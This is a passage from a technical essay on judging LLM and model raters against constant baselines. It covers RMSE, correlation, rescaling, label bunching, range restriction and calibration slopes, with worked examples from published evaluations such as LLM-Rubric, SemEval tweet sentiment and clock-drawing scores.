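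Skill can never exceed r², because the other two terms in the decomposition can only reduce it. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) therefore recommends treating r² as a measure of potential skill, not actual skill. The essay LLM's potential skill is 0.12 and its actual skill is −1.19, which are the two versions of R squared described earlier.

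### The most that rescaling can achieve

A rater reaches its potential when k equals r and b is zero. Any rater with a positive correlation can get there by replacing each score x with

ȳ + (r/k)(x − x̄)

Rescaling the ratings with the straight line that minimizes RMSE leaves their correlation with the labels, r, unchanged. The RMSE is then the standard deviation of the labels times √(1 − r²). *Potential root mean square error skill score* (Mayer and Yang, 2024) gives the same expression for solar power forecasts.

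For the ten essays, the LLM's scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 3.18, 3.41, 3.65 and 3.88. Its RMSE falls from 1.18 to 0.75, just below the mean's 0.80. Both the correction and the mean are oracles, because they are calculated from the teacher's grades for the same ten essays. A real recalibration would have to fit the line to other labelled essays and would probably do a little worse.

The table shows how much an unbiased rater can gain at different correlations, as a change in RMSE relative to always predicting the mean.

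| r | Best possible change in RMSE (k = r) | Change if scores are as spread out as labels (k = 1) | Spread ratio at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2% | +26% | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | −5% | +18% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | −8% | +10% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | −29% | −23% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | −56% | −55% | 1.8 |

Halving the baseline's RMSE requires a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87. At a correlation of 0.3, an unbiased rater can reduce the RMSE by at most 5%, but can increase it by 18% just by spreading its ratings as widely as people do. Weakly correlated raters therefore often lose to the mean, and whether one narrowly wins or loses depends mostly on how it uses the scale.

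Psychologists noticed long ago that a weak correlation reduces error very little. *Employment Psychology*, an old textbook on choosing workers, plots √(1 − r²), which the statistician Truman Kelley had named the coefficient of alienation. In its plot, the error at a correlation of 0.30 is nearly as large as at 0.10, while the error at 0.95 is only about half as large as at 0.75.

Differences in scaling can look like differences in quality, as in Mayer and Yang's comparison of forecasts from 32,400 versions of a solar power model. Relative to a baseline that mixed climatology and persistence, the version with the lowest RMSE had an RMSE skill score of 36.13%, and the version with the lowest MAE had one of 33.65%. After the best linear rescaling, the scores would be 36.42% and 36.07%. The two versions contained almost equally good information about the weather, but the first was better scaled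 for squared error.

Rescaling along a curve can reduce the error further, because it can also change the correlation. For the ten essays, replacing each of the LLM's scores with the average grade of the essays given that score yields an RMSE of 0.71. But each score has only two to four essays, so much of this extra gain is probably luck.

### What a lower squared error costs

The spread that minimizes squared error isn't the best for every measure. The next table compares different corrections to the LLM's scores on the ten essays. The scores' correlation with the teacher's grades is 0.34 in all four LLM rows.

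| Scores | k | b | RMSE | MAE | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, uncorrected | 1.46 | 0.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| LLM, with the teacher's average | 1.46 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| LLM, with the teacher's average and spread | 1.00 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| LLM, rescaled for squared error | 0.34 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Always 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Always 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0 |

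Matching the teacher's average and spread gives the highest QWK, but the RMSE is still worse than the mean's, as it always is when r is below 0.5. Rescaling the scores to minimize squared error gives a lower RMSE than the mean but reduces QWK by a third. QWK equals 2rk / (1 + k² + b²). For an unbiased rater, this is highest when k is 1, so developers who tune a rater for QWK will tend to give it a wider spread than those who tune it for RMSE.

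The rescaled LLM still has a higher MAE than "always 4", and no other rule for converting its scores could beat that baseline on these essays. For each score the LLM gave, 4 is a median of the teacher's grades for the essays that received it, so no other prediction gives a lower absolute error. A rater's scores can therefore correlate positively with the teacher's grades without helping to reduce absolute error.

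Gupta and colleagues object to squared error because it favours models that vary too little, which tend to underestimate floods and overestimate low flows. When they tuned a model of Austria's Pitten River for the highest NSE, the model's correlation with the observed flow was 0.86 and its spread ratio was 0.90, not far above the optimum for that correlation. They propose an alternative, now called the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which rewards a spread ratio of 1.

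The same objection applies to grading. After rescaling, the LLM's lowest prediction is 3.18, so a school looking for essays graded 2 would find none. Its predictions are closer to the grades on average because it no longer predicts that any essay is very good or very bad. If the aim is to find the weakest pupils, the school could take the lowest-scoring essays, which are the same before and after rescaling.

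### LLM-Rubric

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) includes an early comparison between an LLM and the constant, with enough figures to test the formula. The LLM, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, predicted how satisfied people were with conversations about Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. This model is far behind current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

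The human judges rated their satisfaction from 1 to 4. The synthetic data set has 250 dialogues in which an LLM also played the user. Three judges from a pool of 24 rated each dialogue, giving 741 usable ratings. For the real data set, 13 of these judges held 223 conversations with the chatbots and rated their own.

Hashemi and colleagues tried three ways of using the LLM's answer to the satisfaction question. The simplest takes the most likely answer. The second takes the expected value, which is the average of the four possible answers weighted by the LLM's probability for each. The third trains a small neural network to predict each judge's rating from those probabilities. Their full method, LLM-Rubric, also uses the LLM's answers to eight more specific questions.

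The table compares these with a constant, the mean rating in the training data. It also shows the lowest RMSE possible at each correlation, which is the standard deviation of the labels times √(1 − r²). The standard deviation is about 0.82 for the synthetic dialogues, judging by the constant's RMSE, and about 0.79 for the real ones, judging by the figures for each chatbot.

| Prediction | Synthetic: RMSE | r | Lowest possible RMSE | Real: RMSE | r | Lowest possible RMSE |
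|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.82 | undefined | – | 0.82 | undefined | – |
| LLM's most likely answer | 0.984 | 0.153 | 0.81 | 1.186 | 0.106 | 0.79 |
| LLM's expected value | 0.856 | 0.182 | 0.81 | 0.901 | 0.143 | 0.79 |
| Calibrated answer | 0.801 | 0.198 | 0.80 | 0.784 | 0.211 | 0.78 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.75 | 0.422 | 0.350 | 0.74 |

The LLM's own answers lose to the constant on both data sets, although their correlations with the judges' ratings are significantly better than those of random guesses. Hashemi and colleagues don't report the spread or bias of these answers, but we can calculate the spread ratio from the formula if we assume there was no bias. On the synthetic dialogues, the ratio would be about 0.83 for the most likely answers and 0.53 for the expected values. To beat the constant, they needed ratios below 0.31 and 0.36, respectively. If the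 answers were biased, the spread was somewhat smaller. Taking the expected value probably helped mainly by moving the predictions towards the middle, since the correlation hardly changed.

With an r of 0.198, the formula gives a best possible RMSE of about 0.80 on the synthetic dialogues. The calibrated answer reached 0.801, so better scaling could not have improved it noticeably.

Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the LLM can't help assess satisfaction until it also answers the more specific questions. That seems right if the aim is to predict individual ratings closely, but even a weak correlation can help people choose which dialogues to look at first.

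Some of the LLM's answers to the specific questions were much worse. When it rated whether the chatbot avoided redundancy in the real dialogues, its expected value had a correlation of 0.03 with the judges' ratings and an RMSE of 1.726. The judges' ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the LLM's error was about two and a half times the error from always predicting their mean.

### How the full method works

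LLM-Rubric uses all of these answers as evidence, even when they are poor predictions on their own. The eight specific questions cover naturalness, citations, conciseness and similar qualities. The LLM answers each question separately, and the neural network takes its probabilities for every possible answer as inputs.

The network has two hidden layers. The judges share some of its weights, and others are specific to each judge, so it can learn that one judge rarely gives a 4 or that another cares a lot about citations. For each judge, it outputs a probability for every possible rating. The final prediction is the mean of that distribution, which minimizes expected squared error. Hashemi and colleagues first trained the network to predict the judges' answers to all nine questions, then trained it further on satisfaction alone.

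They tested the method on held-out synthetic dialogues, and then on the real dialogues after training only on synthetic ones. They report an RMSE of 0.396 on the synthetic dialogues, less than half the constant baseline's, and conclude that the method explains about three quarters of the variance in the judges' ratings.

This network has separate weights for each judge, so a single constant for all judges is not an ideal baseline for it. The judges used the scale very differently, and removing the judge-specific weights raised the RMSE on the real dialogues from 0.422 to 0.601. A group-mean baseline, which predicts each judge's average rating in the training data, would have shown how much of the gain came from accounting for the judges' habits.

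Researchers are still working on the same problem with newer models. In *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026) train regression models that use an LLM judge's score and written rationale to improve the score. They describe LLMs as good at qualitative evaluation but often poor at predicting numeric scores.

### A consistency check

The RMSE and correlation in the last row of the table can't both describe the same predictions, pooled over all the ratings. With a label standard deviation of about 0.82 and a correlation of 0.401, the RMSE cannot be lower than about 0.75, but the table reports 0.396.

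The formula applies to the neural network's final predictions however complex the network is, so their skill can't exceed the square of their own correlation. That square is only 0.16, but an RMSE of 0.396 corresponds to a skill of 1 − (0.396/0.82)², or 0.77.

To reach an RMSE of 0.396, the predictions would need a correlation of at least 0.88. Hashemi and colleagues report a much lower correlation, 0.611, on the same dialogues for a version of the network that was also given the judge's own answers to the eight specific questions. They call this version a rough upper bound on the method's performance.

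The real dialogues have the same problem. With a correlation of 0.350, the RMSE can be no lower than about 0.74, but the reported value is 0.422. The discrepancy is even clearer when the network runs without the question about whether citations are present. The reported correlation is then 0.075, which could make the RMSE at most 0.3% lower than predicting the mean would, but the reported RMSE is 0.573.

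Hashemi and colleagues say the correlation measures how well the predictions rank pairs of dialogues and judges, but they don't explain how they combined errors across judges or cross-validation rounds. argolab's *LLMRubric*, a later package that extends the method, lists RMSE and correlation among its outputs, and its documentation doesn't explain the pooling either.

The estimate of how much the eight extra questions helped depends on which reported figure is pooled. If 0.401 is the pooled correlation on the synthetic dialogues, LLM-Rubric's RMSE can be at most about 8% lower than the constant's. If 0.396 is the pooled RMSE, it is 52% lower than the constant's, and the pooled correlation must be more than twice the reported 0.401.

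## How do labels bunched on a few levels make errors look small?

A rater with an MAE of 0.6 misses the label by a little over half a level on average. Whether that is good depends on how much the labels vary. If each level from 1 to 5 is equally common, always answering 3 gives an MAE of 1.2, twice the rater's. If nearly all the labels are 3s and 4s, always answering 3 can beat the rater.

The table shows six sets of labels on a five-point scale. MAE and within-one accuracy each have their own best constant. The last column gives the skill score of a rater with an MAE of 0.6.

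| Labels | Share of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s (%) | MAE, best constant | Within-one, best constant | Skill at an MAE of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at the two ends | 40, 10, 0, 10, 40 | 1.80 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Even | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1.20 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Peak in the middle | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.25 |
| Mostly 3s and 4s | 0, 5, 50, 40, 5 | 0.55 | 95% | −0.09 |
| Tweets | 0.7, 10.7, 48.9, 38.0, 1.9 | 0.54 | 97% | −0.12 |
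| Mostly 3s | 0, 10, 80, 10, 0 | 0.20 | 100% | −2.00 |

Five of the rows are invented. The tweets come from *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2019), which describes a competition to predict how positive 20,632 tweets were about a given topic, from highly negative (1) to highly positive (5). Almost half the labels were neutral, even though the organisers had tried to reduce that number. They dropped tweets without any emotional words and, when they had to average crowd workers' ratings, rounded away from neutral at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

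The constants in the table are oracles, chosen using the test labels. The median label of the 6,000 training tweets was "positive", and always predicting that would have given an MAE of 0.74 on the test tweets, compared with 0.54 for the oracle constant, "neutral".

When labels are bunched, a rater can also lower its MAE just by moving its scores towards the middle. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes LLMs marking short physics essays. Adding example essays to the prompt narrowed the spread of the LLMs' marks and brought their average closer to the human one, but their rank agreement with the human marks was still indistinguishable from zero. The human markers barely agreed with each other (average rho 0.054), so there may have been little consistent ranking for the LLMs to learn.

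### Within-one accuracy and exact agreement

If the labels cover only three adjacent levels, a constant prediction of the middle level is within one level of every label. Its within-one accuracy is therefore 100%, which no rater can beat.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 27B that had been fine-tuned on 480 graded essays. The 12,100 test essays came from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and their public labels have three bands, low (11.0% of essays), medium (54.3%) and high (34.7%). The model was within one band of the label for 99.98% of the essays, which Gayed takes as evidence that its errors are small. But answering "medium" every time would have been within one band for 100% of them, because low and high are each one band away from medium.

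The model is much better than that constant. It matches the exact band for 77.8% of the essays, compared with 54.3% for always predicting "medium", and its MAE is 0.22 bands, compared with 0.46. Only within-one accuracy can't show this improvement, although it is the most impressive of these figures.

Exact agreement also depends on how the labels are distributed. The model matched the band for 77.5% of the essays by Spanish speakers and 78.5% of those by Chinese speakers. Always answering "medium" would match 51.2% and 66.1%, respectively, so the model's gain over the constant is 26 percentage points for the Spanish speakers' essays and 12 for the Chinese speakers', even though its agreement is about the same for both.

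Raw agreement can also make LLM judges look better than they are. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the exact agreement of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their chance-corrected agreement. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), older LLMs marked trivia answers as correct or incorrect. Even judges that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers could give a model a score more than 10 points away from the one humans gave it.

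### Sentiment in *The Old Man and the Sea*

*Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (Suslov and Hashimoto, 2026) reports a case where an LLM ranked items well but did clearly worse than a constant prediction. Gemma 4 31B scored 10,889 sentences, each taken from a different novel, on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 10 (most positive). Suslov and Hashimoto then trained several sizes of BERT, a much smaller kind of language model, to predict Gemma's scores.

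They tested all the models on 1,923 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The labels were the average scores of two human annotators, and 84.1% of them were between 4 and 6. The baseline always predicted 5. The smallest model, BERT-tiny, had learned to do the same, so their results list the two in one row.

The table includes three of the five other BERT models. The last column gives the MAE on the 1,618 near-neutral sentences, derived from the other figures by subtraction.

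| Prediction | MAE, all | Within-one, all | Kendall's tau, all | MAE, 305 non-neutral | MAE, near-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.822 | 0.741 | 0.604 | 1.116 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.887 | 0.75 |
| BERT-base | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.73 |
| BERT-small | 0.717 | 0.837 | 0.468 | 0.982 | 0.67 |
| Always 5 | 0.597 | 0.841 | undefined | 1.962 | 0.34 |

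No model had a lower MAE than the constant, including two sentiment classifiers trained on tweets. In these five rows, the MAE improves from top to bottom while the rank correlation gets worse. The two remaining BERT models don't fit this pattern, but the five rows show that choosing a model by MAE alone would be misleading.

Gemma's tau of 0.604 is high. Among the pairs of sentences to which both Gemma and the annotators gave unequal scores, Gemma put at least 80% in the annotators' order. Its scores therefore contained plenty of information about the sentences, and it lost to the constant mainly because it used the scale differently from the annotators. Gemma seems to spread its scores more widely than they did. It scored only 57.9% of the training sentences between 4 and 6, although those came from other books. Suslov and Hashimoto also noticed that it was too negative about sentences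 describing violence or death, even when the context was positive, which probably added to its error on a novel about killing a fish.

Rescaling can correct a mismatch like this. Suslov and Hashimoto leave calibration for future research, so we don't know whether Gemma would have beaten the constant after rescaling, but it probably would have, given its strong rank correlation.

Gemma did worse than "always 5" on Hemingway's book because only 16% of the sentences were non-neutral. Its average error was 0.85 levels lower than the constant's on those sentences but 0.43 levels higher on near-neutral ones. If those differences stayed the same, Gemma would beat the constant on any book where more than about a third of the sentences were non-neutral.

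The BERT models' results on Gemma's own labels support this. On 1,089 held-out sentences scored by Gemma, BERT-large had an MAE of 0.838, worse than its 0.769 on the Hemingway sentences. But Gemma's labels varied much more, and BERT-tiny's nearly constant predictions had an MAE of 1.353. BERT-large therefore beat the constant on Gemma's labels, even though it had lost to the constant on the Hemingway sentences with a lower error.

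### The forecaster's dilemma

Suslov and Hashimoto argue that finding emotional passages may matter more to literary scholars than scoring neutral ones accurately, so they report results for the 305 non-neutral sentences separately. This is a common remedy for bunched labels, but it makes the constant baseline look worse than it should. Every label in the subset is below 4 or above 6, so always predicting 5 must give a within-one accuracy of zero.

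A more serious problem is that selecting items by their labels rewards exaggeration. Suppose 100 essays have ten 1s, eighty 3s and ten 5s. A rater answers only 1 or 5, and picks the right one for 60% of the 20 essays labeled 1 or 5. On those 20 essays, the rater's MAE is 1.6, which beats the 2.0 from always answering 3. On all 100 essays, the rater's MAE is 1.92, compared with 0.40 for always answering 3.

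*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can make even the best possible forecaster look bad. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The unconditional forecaster always predicts 0, the overall mean. The extremist also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it.

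| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MSE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% | MSE, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Most of those outcomes were extreme partly because of unpredictable noise. On average, the perfect forecast is a third of the outcome, so a sensible forecaster seems too cautious when we look only at extreme cases. The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part was large enough, the perfect forecaster also did best on the extreme outcomes.

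The same bias affects the non-neutral sentences, but it doesn't seem to explain why BERT-base beat Gemma. A model that exaggerated would do worse on near-neutral sentences, but BERT-base's error was slightly lower than Gemma's there too. Reporting the errors for both subsets and the total lets readers check this.

A safer way to study extreme cases is to select them by the prediction. For example, one could take all the sentences that Gemma scored below 4 and compare its scores with the annotators'. If Gemma exaggerates, the annotators' average will be noticeably closer to neutral than Gemma's. Lerch and colleagues see no problem with this kind of selection, because a well-calibrated forecast remains unbiased within each group selected this way. However, each model selects different sentences, so the models' errors on them aren't directly comparable.

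If raters give probabilities for each level, the evaluator can also put extra weight on certain thresholds instead of certain outcomes. The rater states the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and so on, and the evaluator computes a squared error for each probability. The evaluator can then give the error at the highest threshold more weight, but must do so for every item, including those with low labels. In the simulation, a score of this kind ranked the perfect forecaster first again and the extremist last. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasters was better, so the extra complexity may not be worth it.

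### Balanced samples and per-level averages

Two other remedies keep all the levels but give each one equal weight. Balanced sampling chooses the same number of test items from each level, as Zhang and colleagues did with their clock drawings. Per-level averaging, also called macro-averaging, keeps every item, calculates the error separately for each level, and averages the results:

per-level MAE = (1/K) Σ MAEₖ

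where K is the number of levels and MAEₖ is the MAE on items with label k. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) credits this measure to Baccianella and colleagues (2009). *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction* (2026) uses it for monsters in tabletop role-playing games, because low-level monsters are far more common than high-level ones.

On a five-point scale, always answering 3 has a per-level MAE of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 1.2. Always answering 2 or 4 gives 1.4, and always answering 1 or 5 gives 2.0. These values don't depend on how common each level is, so bunched labels can't make a constant's error look small.

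The choice of average can reverse a comparison with the constant. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019) reports both plain and per-level MAE for 15 teams that predicted the sentiment of English tweets on a five-point scale, before LLM raters existed. Always predicting "neutral" gave a plain MAE of 0.525, which only two teams beat, and a per-level MAE of 1.200, which 13 teams beat.

The official winner, BB_twtr, had the lowest per-level MAE, 0.481, but its plain MAE of 0.554 was worse than the constant's. The team OMAM had the lowest plain MAE, 0.475, but tied for tenth on per-level MAE, with 0.895. BB_twtr was probably much better than OMAM at recognising strong opinions but less accurate on the typical tweet.

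Weighting levels equally doesn't fully avoid the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch and colleagues explain that when an evaluation weights outcomes, forecasters score best by multiplying their true probabilities by the same weights. Per-level averaging weights each item by one over the number of items at its level, so a rater can score better by overpredicting rare levels.

For example, suppose a system assigns a tweet a 40% chance of being neutral, 50% positive and 10% highly positive. The best prediction for plain MAE is the median, "positive". But only 1.9% of the 2016 tweets were highly positive. Dividing each probability by how common its level is, then rescaling to total 100%, gives 11%, 17% and 72%. The best prediction for per-level MAE is therefore "highly positive", even though the system gave that level only a 10% chance.

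Balanced sampling creates the same incentive, although both methods are safer than scoring only the extremes because exaggerating about ordinary items still increases a rater's error. Rare levels also make the results less certain. If we calculated a single per-level MAE for all the 2016 tweets, the 138 highly negative ones would carry a fifth of the weight, and each would count 73 times as much as a neutral one. Balanced sampling weights items equally but discards most of the common ones. With 138 tweets per level, it would use 690 of the 20,632.

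Weighting the levels equally is reasonable if they all matter equally, but the result estimates the average error in use only if the levels are equally common there. Plain MAE estimates that error if the test items are typical of those in use.

### Range restriction

Bunched labels can also make a rater look worse than it is by lowering its correlation with the labels. Psychologists call this range restriction. It is a familiar problem with admission tests, because universities only learn how well the students they admit perform.

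*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated 1,000 applicants and admitted the top fifth based on the sum of a test score and school grades. The test's correlation with success was 0.57 among all applicants but only 0.37 among those admitted. A small part of the drop came from a negative correlation between test scores and grades among those admitted, because applicants with poor grades needed high test scores to get in. Correcting for this raised the correlation only to 0.40. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks those who passed.

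To see how this works for a rater, suppose that its scores rise in a straight line with the labels, plus noise that is equally large at every level. Choosing items with less varied labels leaves the noise unchanged, so noise makes up a larger share of the differences between scores. If r is the correlation on the narrow set, and u is the standard deviation of the labels on a wider set divided by that on the narrow set, the correlation on the wider set is

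R = ur / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives this formula, by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, for applicants selected by their test scores. The same algebra applies when selection is by label.

The labels for the 2016 tweets have a standard deviation of 0.71. In a perfectly balanced sample it would be 1.41, so u is 2. A system with a correlation of 0.50 on the original tweets would have a correlation of about 0.76 on the balanced sample, even though the system had not improved. Correlations from balanced and unbalanced test sets are therefore not comparable.

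The comparison with the mean changes too. An unbiased rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 at every level has an RMSE of 0.8 on both sets of tweets. Its skill score for squared error is 0.68 on the balanced sample but −0.28 on the original tweets, where predicting the mean gives a lower squared error. Its correlation with the labels of the original tweets would still be 0.66.

In Gayed's results, the model had a QWK of 0.687 on essays by Arabic speakers and 0.531 on those by German speakers, its lowest for any group. But it matched the human band about equally often, for 76.1% and 76.5% of the essays respectively, and it never missed by more than one band in either group. Its mean squared errors were therefore also close, at 0.239 and 0.235. The whole difference in QWK comes from the error expected after shuffling the scores, which was about 0.76 for the Arabic speakers but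 0.50 for the German speakers, because nearly all the German speakers' essays were medium or high. Gayed suggests that the low German QWK partly reflects the difficulty of the high band, but the model was more accurate on German speakers' high-band essays than on any other group's.

Rank correlations have the same problem. *Beyond Correlation* (Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines, 2024) studied software that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings and images. The correlations between predictions and ratings fell considerably when calculated only for the worst or best items. The paper proposes counting only pairs where the confidence intervals of the average human ratings don't overlap, and measuring how often the software puts those pairs in the right order. This measure was more stable across narrow ranges. It also doesn't reward exaggerated predictions, because only their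 order counts. But it needs several ratings per item, and it excludes pairs with similar ratings, which may matter most in practice.

Researchers can also mistake the cause of a low correlation. An earlier study had concluded that automatic measures of summary quality disagree strongly about good summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiments and found the same disagreement within any narrow range of quality, including among bad summaries. They suggest that the measures disagree because summaries of similar quality are hard to rank.

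Thorndike's formula can estimate what a correlation would be on more varied items, but its assumptions are doubtful near the ends of a short scale, because scores can't go past them. The correction also makes sense only if the rater will be used on those more varied items. A funder who wants an LLM to rank only shortlisted applications needs the lower, uncorrected correlation.

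## Why do model scores cluster near the middle of the scale?

On a five-point scale, a model may give nearly every item a 3 or a 4. This can happen for at least three reasons, and a histogram of the scores can look much the same for each.

- **Central tendency.** An LLM avoids the end points even when it can tell which items belong there. Human raters often do this too.
- **Collapse to the mean.** A model trained on labels has learned almost nothing about the items, so it keeps its training error low by predicting roughly the average label every time.
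- **Calibrated shrinkage.** A model knows something about the items but is rarely sure of an extreme score, so it moves its predictions towards the average by the right amount. Among the items that it scores 3.4, the labels average 3.4.

Stretching the scores would help an LLM that avoids the end points. It would increase the squared error of a calibrated model, and it can't fix a model whose scores have collapsed to a single value.

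### Why good predictions vary less than labels

Suppose a rater reads an impressive essay and thinks the teacher has a 50% chance of giving it a 5, a 30% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 3. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 4.3. The rater should predict a 5 only when certain of a 5, and the lowest grade only when certain of that grade. The best predictions therefore vary less than the grades, and their spread ratio k equals the correlation r, as the error formula showed.

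*Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes this effect in a neural network that overestimated the smallest values and underestimated the largest. The network can predict only the part of each true value that depends on its inputs, so its predictions are closer to the mean than the true values are.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, calculate the size of the effect for least-squares regression. When a label is one level above the mean, the average prediction is r² levels above the mean. If the mean grade is 3 and r is 0.5, essays graded 5 get an average prediction of 3.5. The model underrates those essays by a level and a half, but stretching its predictions would increase the squared error. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024)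 treats the pull towards the mean as a fault and proposes a way to remove it, but reports that the corrected models generally have a higher mean squared error.

Shrunken scores are better for predicting individual grades, but Lee and Chen have good reason to want to remove the shrinkage, because it can badly distort an analysis that treats the scores as real grades. Suppose researchers use predicted grades to estimate how much an hour of tutoring helps. If tutoring is related to the predictions only through the real grades, the estimated benefit is r² times the true one, or a quarter of it when r is 0.5.

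### The calibration slope

Scores are too close together when r/k, the slope of the straight line that predicts the labels from the scores, is above 1. They are too spread out when the slope is below 1, and their spread is right when it equals 1.

Medical researchers use the same test for predicted risks, usually after converting them to log-odds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its slope was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predictions was about right. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) calls predictions under-confident when the slope is above 1 and over-confident when it is below 1.

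The next table applies the test to the ten essays and adds a cautious rater. This rater gives a 3 to every essay that the teacher graded 2 or 3, and a 4 to the rest.

| Scores | Range | k | r | Slope, grades on scores | Slope, scores on grades | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious rater | 3 to 4 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.42 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| LLM, rescaled for squared error | 3.18 to 3.88 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
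| Always 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0.80 |
| LLM, uncorrected | 2 to 5 | 1.46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.18 |

All the scores in the top three rows are between 3 and 4, but only the cautious rater's scores understate the differences between essays. The essays it scores 3 have an average grade of 2.75, and those it scores 4 have an average of 4.17, so its scores could be further apart without becoming less accurate.

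The regression should predict grades from scores, but it is easy to reverse the two. The slope of scores on grades equals rk, which is below 1 in every row. Treating 1 as the target for that slope would make the rescaled LLM look far more compressed than the cautious rater, even though the LLM's spread is exactly right for how strongly its scores correlate with the grades.

Gayed sorted the fine-tuned Gemma model's half-point scores into the three bands, and both slopes in the results are below 1. Essays scored one band higher had labels only about 0.76 bands higher on average, so the banded scores were slightly too spread out. Essays labeled one band higher got scores only about 0.65 bands higher on average, which looks like compression when considered alone.

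Comparing standard deviations can't show whether scores are too compressed either, though Kucia and colleagues use this comparison to detect compression in essay scores. The right spread ratio equals the correlation r, so a ratio of 0.6 is too low if r is 0.9 and too high if r is 0.3.

Real models can also have slopes above 1. *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions* (2020) tested random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on seven data sets. All seven models made predictions too close to the mean. Adjusting the slopes to 1 left curved patterns in the errors, so a plot of the average label at each score is useful alongside a fitted line.

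The slope has two other limitations. When a model has almost collapsed, its scores vary so little that the slope is mostly noise, and r and k are more informative. The slope also depends on the mix of items. Suppose a calibrated rater's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the labels, and we then test it on a balanced sample in which the labels' standard deviation is twice as large. If its scores depend on the labels in the same way as before, the slope rises from 1 to 1.9, which makes the rater look badly compressed even though only the sample has changed.

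Evaluators can use labelled items to correct a poor slope, usually with little effect on the ranking. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), the median rank correlation of LLM judges was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

### The clock-drawing audit

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that LLMs avoid the end points. Their 597 clock drawings include 100 at each level from 1 to 5 and all 97 available at level 0. They compared LLMs with image models, including a Vision Transformer (ViT) and ResNet-101, an older type of network. The image models were trained on other drawings from the same survey.

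No constant baseline is reported, but it can be calculated from the label counts. Of all constant predictions, 3 gives the best MAE and within-one accuracy, and the mean, 2.51, gives the best RMSE.

| Rater | MAE | RMSE | Within-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant for each measure | 1.49 | 1.70 | 50% |
| ResNet-101, trained | 1.46 | 1.90 | 61% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 1.18 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 1.17 | 82% |
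| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 92% |
| GPT-5 with 30 example drawings | 0.56 | 0.84 | 94% |
| ViT, trained | 0.52 | 0.87 | 91% |

Every LLM clearly beats the constant, but ResNet-101 doesn't. The 95% confidence interval for its MAE, 1.36 to 1.56, includes the constant's 1.49, and its RMSE is worse. ResNet-101 was within one level of the true level more often than the constant, so it had learned something, but it also made many large errors.

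GPT-5's errors were concentrated at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings labelled 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 labelled 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score even less often, to only three of the 100 drawings labelled 5. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5's scores for 386 drawings from Thailand.

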